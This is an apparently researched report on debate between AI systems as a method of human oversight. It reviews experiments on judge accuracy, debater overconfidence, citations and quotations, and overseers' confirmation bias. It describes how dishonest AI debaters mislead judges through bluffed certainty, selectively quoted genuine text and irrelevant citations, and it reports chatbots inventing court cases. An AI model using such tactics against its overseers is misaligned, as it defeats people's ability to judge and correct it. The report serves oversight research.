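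Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their chances should average about 50%. Instead, they averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. Models that debated copies of themselves also grew more confident. Even when the researchers told these models that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate rose from 50% to 57.1%.

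Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite research in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. But the humans' estimates varied much more than the AI systems' opening estimates, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with about 8. Many of the human debaters must therefore have had serious doubts, which a judge might have been able to notice.

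Private estimates don't show how confident a speech sounds. In one version of the experiment, each model could see its opponent's estimates, and the models' confidence still rose from 63.5% to 74.2%. No human judge saw these numbers, and the motions had no correct answer.

When AI systems discuss factual questions, their stated confidence reveals little about whether they are right. It should be more informative than the confidence of a debater with an assigned side, because each system chooses its own answer and may change it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity (2026)* examined 24,500 answers that models gave before a discussion. About 75% of the answers were right, but the models' stated confidence averaged 99.5% when they were right and 97.2% when they were wrong.

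Discussion doesn't seem to fix overconfidence. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems (2026)*, confidence rose by 10.5 points when discussions ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points when they ended with a right one. The systems that were wrong finished with nearly 90% confidence. In *CRAwDAD (2025)*, two models debated questions about cause and effect, and neither became less confident when defending an answer. Their arguments were more useful than their confidence. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence.

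When both debaters always sound certain, a judge can't use confidence to tell which one is honest. As a hypothetical contrast, suppose that honest debaters sound certain in 90% of debates and dishonest ones in 60%, independently of each other. Exactly one side will sound certain in 42% of debates, and a judge who picks that side will be right in 86% of those debates.

| Honest side sounds certain | Dishonest side sounds certain | Debates where only one side sounds certain | Accuracy of picking that side |
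|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 42% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 42% | 14% |

If both kinds of debater sound certain 90% of the time, the two sides will differ in confidence less often, and the difference will be useless to the judge when it does appear. The judge then has to rely on the arguments or on some other presentation cue.

The situation in the last row is worse for the judge than having no cue. It could happen if developers trained an AI to admit its doubts and it then faced an opponent that bluffed. A judge who relied on the confidence heuristic would usually side with the bluffer.

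AI systems can be made less overconfident. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to consider why their opponent might win, the debaters' confidence rose by only about 3 points during a debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate (2026)* describes using reinforcement learning to train models to state higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong. But that training rewards correct answers, whereas debate used for oversight rewards winning. If judges prefer the more confident side, a debater that admits doubt will lose verdicts, and training will teach it to stop admitting doubt.

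## Do citations and quotations help judges or mislead them?

Citations and quotations can help judges or mislead them. They help people reject wrong answers when it takes little effort to open the source and see whether it supports the claim. But even irrelevant citations appear to make people trust an answer a little more, though not every study finds this. Most of the evidence comes from people using a chatbot or reviewing a single AI answer, with no opponent to object. Some debate experiments add an opponent, and because the judge cannot read the source text, software marks which quotations are genuine.

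### Citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got addresses from a web search for pages relevant to the answer. Others got addresses from searches for other people's questions, so their citations were effectively random.

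Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain of about 0.4 points is small, roughly a sixth of a standard deviation, and most of it came with the first citation.

Ding and colleagues also report that people trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with valid ones, but most of that gap is probably chance. The two kinds of answer looked identical until someone hovered over a citation number, which people did for only 10% of the cited answers. Hovering would have had to lower those ratings by nearly three points to produce the gap, but answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes chance differences look significant. For the same reason, the overall effect of citations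 is less certain than the paper reports.

The experiment recorded hovering, not clicks, so it doesn't show what happens when people read the sources. Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. Checking a random citation didn't lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers. In Tenney and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, one exposed error damaged a confident witness's credibility on other matters, perhaps because a false statement is more striking than an irrelevant web address.

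Warren and colleagues found less evidence of an effect in a larger study, where they showed some participants a screenshot of a chatbot's answer with source icons underneath. Participants could not open the sources, so the icons could work only as a cue. People did not rate these answers significantly more accurate or trustworthy than answers without icons. The icons may have been less noticeable than citation numbers in the text, or the effect may be too small to find reliably.

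### Choosing between two cited answers

Citations might matter more when a judge chooses between two sides than when a judge rates one answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a website where people choose between two anonymous AI answers to their own question. The site works like the French site compar:IA, except that its AI systems could search the web. The two systems didn't argue with each other on either site.

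The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses, and added features of the answers:

logit P(A beats B) = *s*_A − *s*_B + *β*(*x*_A − *x*_B)

Here *s* is a system's strength, *x* is the normalised value of a feature such as the number of cited sources, and *β* measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, *β* was 0.209, so between equally strong systems, an answer one normalised unit ahead would win about 55% of the time. For length, *β* was 0.334, which gives a win rate of about 58%.

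To test whether the sources' content mattered, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each cited page with the claim attached to it in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim were associated with winning (*β* = 0.29), but so were irrelevant ones (*β* = 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These figures are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been more useful in other ways. Some of the irrelevant citations also came close to supporting the claim. For example, the page might be loosely related, or the system's inference might go slightly beyond the page's content. Still, if voters had been opening the pages, supporting citations should have helped noticeably more than irrelevant ones.

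*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), a later study of researchers, found a different pattern. It analysed two collections of votes on AI answers to scientific questions, in which the voters had access to the cited papers. It distinguished the number of citations from their diversity, meaning how evenly they were spread over different sources. Ten citations of one paper have a diversity of 0, and one citation each of ten papers has a diversity of log₂10, or about 3.3.

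| Change in the chance of winning, in percentage points, for a lead of one standard deviation | 12,249 votes by researchers | 169 votes by annotators with PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |

So these voters liked a range of sources but not a large number of citations. The conflict with *Search Arena* may arise partly because *Search Arena* counted the sources an answer cited without separating variety from repetition. Researchers may also be less swayed by citations than the general public.

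The penalty for mismatches is the best sign in these studies that voters checked anything. A mismatch occurs when the text cites a reference number that is missing from the list, or the list includes a source that the text never cites. Looking for mismatches is about the easiest check a reader can do, because it doesn't require opening any of the papers, but it doesn't test whether the papers support the claims.

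### Making the check cheap

People seem to verify AI answers less often than they say they do. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said that they never checked. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students use nine chatbots and asked them to assess the accuracy of each answer, which should have encouraged checking. Even with the chatbot whose references they used most, the students hovered over only about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but the figures are close to those of Ding and colleagues.

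Citations can help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones when the evidence is easy to reach. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about data. Its citations opened a small window showing the steps of the analysis behind a claim. People judged correct claims to be more accurate, and incorrect claims less accurate, with these citations than with no explanation. Showing people the computer code worked less well for incorrect claims, presumably because the code was harder to follow.

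Explanations written by an AI are also easy to read, but they don't provide the same kind of check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to verify facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and a third had an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

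People with the three paragraphs were about as accurate as people with the whole article, and faster. People who read the explanations also saved time but missed more of the errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

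For oversight, the important difference may be who chose the text. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a search program picked paragraphs by matching words, regardless of whether they would lead people to accept the answer, whereas a debater picks quotations to win.

### What a verified quotation guarantees

When judges cannot read the text being debated, quotations are their only direct evidence of what it says. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted the quotations in yellow and listed them beside the debate in the order they appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues used a program that labelled quotations as verified if they matched the text exactly and as unverified otherwise. They told judges to trust only verified quotations.

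Without such a system, Khan and colleagues argue, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. They tested whether the system helped an AI judge. The judge was least accurate when the debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. In these stories, genuine lines that favour the wrong answer are presumably harder to find than false arguments are to write.

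A verified label means only that the quoted words appear in the text. A judge can't tell from it who spoke them, what came before or after, or whether the rest of the text agrees. In the Tangier debate, the software correctly marked a line as genuine, and the judge took this as support for a false claim about who had said it.

Here is an invented example. Two debaters disagree about whether a doctor in a story believes that the village well is safe. The story contains these sentences:

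> "The water is perfectly safe," Dr Hale told the reporters. That evening he drove forty miles to buy bottled water for his children.

The dishonest debater quotes the first sentence, and the software marks it as genuine. The quotation is accurate, including the speaker's name, but the full passage suggests that the doctor was lying. A judge who sees only the first sentence will probably choose the wrong answer. If the honest debater quotes the second sentence, the first becomes evidence of the lie.

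An opponent can fairly easily supply missing context if it takes only one more sentence, but unrepresentative evidence is harder to answer. A strict limit on quotations can make lopsided evidence look balanced. Suppose a medical review covers 12 trials, 11 of which found no benefit from a drug. If one debater quotes the single favourable trial and the other quotes an unfavourable one, both quotations are genuine, but the judge sees one trial on each side. To correct this, the honest debater needs either a sentence in which the review gives the overall count or enough space to quote many more trials.

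In Michael and colleagues' study, human advisers could quote at length and still leave out the passage that mattered. They quoted more of the story per round than the two human debaters did together (402 characters against 362), but judges were less accurate with advisers than with debaters. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, though this percentage is rough because there were only about 25 such verdicts.

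An opponent makes such omissions harder but doesn't prevent them. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side.

Fiction also makes verifying quotations look more useful than it would be elsewhere, because whatever a story says about its characters is true by definition, barring lies and unreliable narrators. A scientific paper can be wrong, so an accurate and representative quotation from it may still support a false answer. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would carry over to debates that draw on published research.

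### False citations in court

Courts offer a real-world comparison because each side cites sources to a judge and has a reason to check the other's. Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly filed documents citing cases that an AI system had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company.

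The total shows that the problem is common, but it doesn't measure how often false citations succeed. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court issued a decision about the material, so false citations that nobody noticed are missing. Some of the growth may also come from courts and lawyers checking citations more carefully.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of them. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge who was overseeing part of the case found the cited decisions persuasive, looked them up to learn more, and discovered that some did not exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge in Georgia issued an order that relied on two cases without noticing that they did not exist. An appeal court overturned the order after the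 other side pointed this out.

All three referees were legally trained and could look up any published case, so they were much better placed to check citations than a judge who can't see the source. But access to the cases alone wasn't enough in Georgia. The judge in *Lacey* seems to have looked up the citations out of interest rather than suspicion, and might not have done so if they had been less persuasive.

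Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, notes that besides invented cases, the database includes false quotations from real cases, misrepresentations of real cases, and cases that a later court had overturned. A search by name exposes an invented case within minutes. A misrepresented case also turns up in a search, so someone has to read the decision to find the problem, just as someone has to read the source to see whether a verified quotation is misleading.

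Checking an opponent's citations can be expensive. In an Alabama case described in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, a court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the time spent dealing with AI fabrications. Such orders move the cost to the person who caused it, but only after someone has done the work. Some courts also try to make lawyers check before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. It also cites research in which specialised legal research tools, which look up real documents before answering, still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

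### When an opponent makes citations informative

An opponent can help most by showing the judge where to look. If the opponent disputes only one of 12 citations and points to the relevant passage, the judge has one passage to read instead of 12 sources. The other 11 citations also become more credible, because someone with a reason to attack them has chosen not to.

This should discourage bad citations as well. Suppose an unsupported citation raises a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points if nobody exposes it, but lowers it by 30 points if somebody does. If *p* is the chance of exposure, the average effect in points is

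5(1 − *p*) − 30*p*

which is positive whenever *p* is below about 14%. A judge who checks one citation in ten, roughly the rate at which Ding and colleagues' participants hovered, leaves the debater 1.5 points better off on average. Now suppose that an opponent spots 80% of unsupported citations and the judge confirms 90% of those objections. The chance of exposure rises to 72%, and the debater loses about 20 points on average.

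The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on two conditions that real debates may not meet. The first is that the opponent can read the source. If a debater cites a private document, or one the opponent has no time to read, the opponent's silence is not evidence that the citation is sound. Michael and colleagues mention a version of this problem in litigation, where lawyers may keep evidence secret before a trial so that the other side is unprepared.

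The other condition is that the judge can resolve a dispute over a citation with little effort. Otherwise a dishonest debater can object to genuine citations as easily as an honest one can object to bad ones. The hidden-text experiments fully meet the first condition but only partly meet the second, because the judge depends on the opponent to quote the missing lines within the space allowed.

Letting the judge open the source would help in the example of the doctor's bottled water, where the answer is in the next sentence. It would help less with the 12 trials, since the judge would have to read much of the review. In a dispute about advanced physics, the judge may open the right page and still not understand it.

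## How often do human judges find the truth in debates between AI systems?

In four experiments that compared debate with consultancy, human judges chose the right answer in 58% to 88% of debates between AI systems, where guessing would be right half the time. The 88% came from debates about stories that the judges could not read. Accuracy was lower, at 58% and 70%, in two experiments with questions about the real world and judges recruited partly for their existing beliefs.

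Research began with human debaters. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired people to write the arguments for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). Recent work, such as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), uses AI systems instead. In all these experiments, judges chose between two answers, one of which was correct.

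| Experiment | Judges | Debaters | Evidence the judge saw | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 crowd workers | People | Excerpts, and the story for 90 seconds | No gain from arguments | Excerpts alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | People | Excerpts, and the story for a few minutes | 72% | 75% with excerpts alone |
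| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 people, mostly student debaters | People | Quotations from a hidden story | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | The same group | GPT-4 | Quotations from a hidden story | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained judges | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations from a hidden story | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% unaided |
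| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, half of them sceptical about COVID-19 science | GPT-4o | Arguments that cited sources | 70% | 60% with consultancy, 63% before the debate |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 people online, half with a false belief | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arguments only | 58% | 49% with consultancy, 41% before the debate |

It is risky to compare the accuracy figures across experiments, and safer to compare them within one, because the experiments used different questions and different kinds of judges.

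### Short debates that did not help

In the first experiment, fourteen professional writers read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question about a story, they argued for the right or the wrong answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three supporting excerpts. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. All the judges could look at the full story for 90 seconds. Some also saw the excerpts, and others saw the excerpts and the arguments.

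The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Judges who later said in a survey that they had read the arguments did no better than those who said they had ignored them. A quarter said they distrusted the arguments, which was reasonable, since half the arguments defended a wrong answer.

The writers had not seen each other's work, so they could not rebut each other's arguments. Parrish and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in their second study, and gave the 16 best judges from a pilot up to five minutes for each verdict. These judges were right 72% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 75% of the time with excerpts alone, which was not a significant difference. They abstained in another 7% or 8% of cases. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result, because reviewers gave a sample of the arguments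 more than 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for the correct answer higher.

Debate could add little in these experiments because the judges could search the story themselves, and the excerpts had already shown them some of the best evidence for each side. An overseer of a very capable AI system would often be unable to search the source material.

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their participants took turns debating and judging, and the judge decided when to end each session. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single human consultant argued for one answer (*p* = 0.04). Dishonest consultants deceived the judge in 40% of their sessions. Because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key, the researchers estimate that even a judge who had read the story would have scored only about 92.5%.

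Judges varied widely in skill. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, which left the other side no chance to reply. Requiring one more round would prevent both kinds of early stopping.

The researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, when the group of participants had changed somewhat, which weakens the comparison. They checked their results with partial controls for this, but with a *p*-value of 0.04, even a small remaining bias could make the difference non-significant.

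### AI systems take over the debating

Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time with two AI debaters and 80% with one AI consultant, and neither figure differed significantly from those for human debaters or consultants.

The AI systems were poor debaters. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave them 1.6 for responding to their opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. About 35% of the text they quoted in debates repeated quotations they had already used, compared with 3% for people. GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Consultancy did well here largely because of this incompetence, which would be a bad thing to rely on with better systems.

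The 78% figure also overstates how useful the AI debates were. On the logarithmic score that the researchers used to rank judges, AI debates averaged −1.20, worse than the −0.89 average for debates between people. The penalty for requesting extra rounds accounts for less than 0.2 of the AI debates' −1.20, and the rest is roughly what a judge would have scored by answering 50% every time. Judges were right far more often than wrong, but their confident mistakes lowered their scores about as much as their correct verdicts raised them.

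Khan and colleagues got much better results with GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a consultant, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Debate therefore cut the error rate by about 70% compared with unaided judges, from 40% to 12%.

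Some judges could question the debaters after each round, while others read a finished transcript. Both groups were equally accurate, which is surprising because judges who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is unclear. The result is also convenient for oversight, because reading a transcript takes a judge less time and several people can judge the same one.

The researchers chose these judges by recruiting 30 people, training them, and keeping the 21 who agreed most with other judges and gave the best explanations, which probably raised accuracy with every method. Better debaters are the obvious explanation for the rise in accuracy from 78% to 88% between the two studies, but the judges, the questions and the number of rounds also changed.

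### Judges who already hold a view

Rahman and colleagues studied judges who already had opinions about the topic being debated, which people almost never have when the topic is a science-fiction story they haven't read. The researchers screened 650 Americans and chose 34 who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. The judges assessed claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They answered before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant. The judges could question the AI systems, which had scientific sources to cite.

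Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The ten-point difference in final accuracy is statistically significant.

To find beliefs that would pull judges towards the wrong answer, Carro and colleagues picked ten scientific and technological developments that many people haven't heard of or don't believe in, such as supersonic aircraft and working quantum computers. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. Roughly half held the false belief. Participants then chose between two more specific statements. In one case, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into such flights and concluded that they were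 not viable.

Next, the participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each had three turns of up to 100 words. In the supersonic debate, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The dishonest one replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The participants then chose again. The project had 507 participants in five conditions, with 92 in this condition. Another 80 questioned a consultant instead, and the rest answered about a related subtopic or went on to discuss the debate with others.

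The table shows accuracy before and after in both studies, split by what the judges believed at the start.

| Study and judges' starting belief | With debate | With consultancy | Debate's lead at the end, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |
| Carro and colleagues, true belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% | 11.9 |
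| Carro and colleagues, false belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 10.1 |

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups of judges. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points in the other group, because the consultant affected the two groups differently. Rahman and colleagues conclude from these leads that debate helps mainstream judges most. But the 4.7-point lead is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference between the two groups (*p* = 0.13), so the study gives no good reason to think that debate suits one group better than the other.

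Consultants reduced mainstream judges' accuracy more than sceptical judges' because mainstream judges were easier to persuade. A consultant argued for the right answer about half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right about 50% of the time, whatever they knew to begin with. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges abandoned the right answer 60% of the time and sceptical judges 39% of the time.

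This experiment was also a mild test of false beliefs, because sceptical judges started almost as accurate as mainstream ones. Their general view of COVID-19 therefore had little to do with which claims they got wrong. The study by Carro and colleagues was a harder test because its judges with false beliefs started at 20% accuracy.

### How good is 57.6%?

Carro and colleagues report that, across all 92 judges, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), while accuracy with consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This supports debate, but less strongly than the 16-point gain suggests.

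The judges' accuracy started below 50% because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false belief. They finished with 53 correct verdicts out of 92, which chance alone could easily produce (*p* ≈ 0.18). A developer who used these verdicts for training would reward the wrong answer more than 40% of the time.

The two groups also started ten points apart. Fewer of the consultancy judges held a false belief (32 of 80, against 45 of 92 debate judges), and those who did were more often right about the specific question. The debate judges therefore had more room to improve.

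The paper tests whether accuracy changed within each condition, but it doesn't report a test comparing debate with consultancy for human judges. Its appendix gives enough figures to calculate one. Judges' final answers were correct in 53 of 92 cases with debate and 39 of 80 with consultancy, which is not a significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.3). Accuracy improved significantly more with debate (*p* ≈ 0.03), though that result might not survive a correction for the study's many comparisons. It is therefore fairly likely that debate improved judgement more than consultancy did, but much less certain that it left judges more accurate.

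Counting which judges switched sides avoids some of the problems with starting rates. Of the 54 judges who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. If the debate had merely confused people into guessing again, both groups should have switched at about the same rate. This roughly happened in consultancy, where 16 of the 39 judges who started with a wrong answer switched, as did 18 of the 41 who started with a right one.

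Even so, most judges with a false belief kept the wrong answer. Debate corrected 13 of the 36 who had started out wrong and misled two of the nine who had started out right.

Another group of 89 judges read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. For example, someone who learned from the supersonic debate that such aircraft existed might work out that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight and not a test. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which is not significantly above chance but is almost the same as for judges who answered about the debate they had read. Carro and colleagues take the similar accuracy as a sign that the benefit of reading a debate carries over, but the uncertainty on the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

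The choice of topics may have helped the honest side. In all ten, the honest debater argued that a technology or discovery exists or is making progress, and the dishonest one argued that it doesn't or can't. The honest debater could therefore name aircraft, dates and missions, while the dishonest one mostly had to deny things. A liar who claims that something exists can invent such details, and a judge with no way to check them might find them just as convincing. The experiment would be more informative if it also included questions where the false position is that something exists.

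### Why hidden stories may produce higher figures

Human judges were right 58% of the time in debates with Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% of the time in Khan and colleagues' debates with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Opus 4.5 is a much stronger model, so weaker debaters can't explain the lower accuracy, but information asymmetry may.

In the hidden-story experiments, each verified quotation gives the judge a fact that both sides must explain. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no private source and their judges no verified evidence. If one debater says Concorde carried passengers and the other says no such aircraft ever worked reliably, a judge who has never heard of Concorde has only the two conflicting claims to go on.

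Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn a belief. They offer this to explain their results with AI judges, but it also fits much of the evidence on human judges. In the 2022 experiments, the arguments didn't help the readers, who could open the story themselves. Rahman and colleagues got an intermediate result with debaters who had scientific sources and judges who already knew something about the pandemic.

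Hiding the source may not be enough, though. Liu and colleagues also hid their detective stories from the judges, who were right only 51% of the time. This may be partly because the dishonest debaters accused the innocent character whom readers had found most suspicious.

Practice may also matter. The judges in the hidden-story experiments judged many debates. In one experiment they first had weeks of training, and in the other they got feedback after every debate. The people Carro and colleagues recruited each judged only one debate, which was about a third shorter than the longest that Khan and colleagues allowed. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A useful first step would be to repeat the debates about supersonic aircraft and quantum computers, adding only verified quotations from published sources.

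For AI oversight, it matters which situation is more realistic. An AI system that has read a company's files or a large body of research resembles the debaters with the hidden story, since it can quote what it found. But a system may also know things from its training that it can't trace to any source. Khan and colleagues say this kind of knowledge is a difficulty for their approach, and limit their conclusions to debates where debaters can provide verified evidence.

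### What the judge's confidence tells

If judges know when they are unsure, a developer can discard the doubtful verdicts and train only on the rest. How well this works varies between experiments.

| Experiment | Accuracy of all verdicts | Verdicts kept | Accuracy of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 88% | Confidence of 75% or more (65% of verdicts) | 94% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | Confidence of 95% or more | 88% |
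| Carro and colleagues, AI debaters | 61% | Confidence of 85% or more (28% of verdicts) | 75% |

The last row combines the single judges with people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, which is why the overall accuracy is 61% and not 58%.

Confident verdicts were more accurate in all three experiments, but confidence was least useful where judges made the most errors. If a developer kept only the confident verdicts of the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, it would keep about two-thirds of the verdicts, and 6% of those would be wrong. With Carro and colleagues' judges, it would discard nearly three-quarters of the verdicts, and a quarter of the rest would still be wrong. The discarded verdicts would be right only about 56% of the time.

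Most judges were also overconfident at the highest confidence levels, and the accuracy of those in the last row was at least ten points below their stated confidence. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study were the exception and tended to be right more often than they expected.

Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if it wasn't). Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy, so debate gave them a more realistic idea of how much they knew. But 0.231 is not a good score. A judge who was right 70% of the time and reported 70% confidence in every verdict would have scored 0.21.

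Consultancy can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a study by Carro and colleagues, judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, average confidence rose from 58% to 68%. A developer who compared the two methods by judges' confidence would wrongly choose consultancy.

Rewards can change how willing judges are to give a verdict. Parrish and colleagues first set rewards that made answering worthwhile for judges who were at least 60% sure, then raised the threshold to 75%. When judges were given arguments and counter-arguments, abstentions rose from 7% to 22%, wrong answers fell from 21% to 13%, and correct answers fell from 72% to 65%. The higher threshold may be better when a wrong verdict does more harm than a missing one, but it leaves the hardest questions without a verdict, and those may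 be the questions on which an AI system most needs supervision.

Debate may help judges more when they start out unsure. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges whose initial confidence was below 40% reached 77% accuracy after a debate and 56% after a consultancy. The gap was smaller among more confident judges. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained more, by about four points, but that difference could be due to chance.

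### When the overseer has heard the AI's answer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, information that fits what one already believes. An overseer who knows that an AI system is usually right may start out believing its answer, then interpret the evidence to fit that belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this in people who were checking answers from a single AI system, not judging a debate.

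The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated which of two answers was right, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They had been told that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

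After this work, participants were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them. They could have done as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. On average, their research increased their confidence in its correct answers and, by a smaller amount, in its wrong ones. One participant wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

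Some increase in confidence after research is reasonable. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing wrong should then be 81% confident in the answer, even if it is a wrong one that the research missed. But average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%, because it drops to zero for those the research exposes. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, so participants either found too few of the errors or gave too little weight to what they found.

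The study can't show how much of this came from seeing the AI's answer first, because every participant saw it. A group that did the same research without knowing GPT-4's answer would help separate confirmation bias from the difficulty of the subjects. The research questions GPT-4 suggested were also of limited help. When its answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

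A person and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone, even if the person never catches an AI error. Someone who knows 40% of the answers for certain and accepts a 70%-accurate AI's answers for the rest will get 82% right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy partly explains the success of an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatted with a language model to answer factual questions. When people ended with the right answer, they had sent fewer messages on average (4.5, against 5.6 when they were wrong), which doesn't suggest that they succeeded through careful cross-examination. The strategy offers no oversight when the questions are too hard for the person to know any of the answers.

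Assigning the sides in a debate makes it harder for judges to defer to the AI system, because they see it argue for both answers and aren't told which one it would have chosen. In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people chat with GPT-3.5 about similar questions, and showed half of them a short AI-written argument for each answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The arguments may have helped a little, but not enough for people to outperform the model they were supposed to check.

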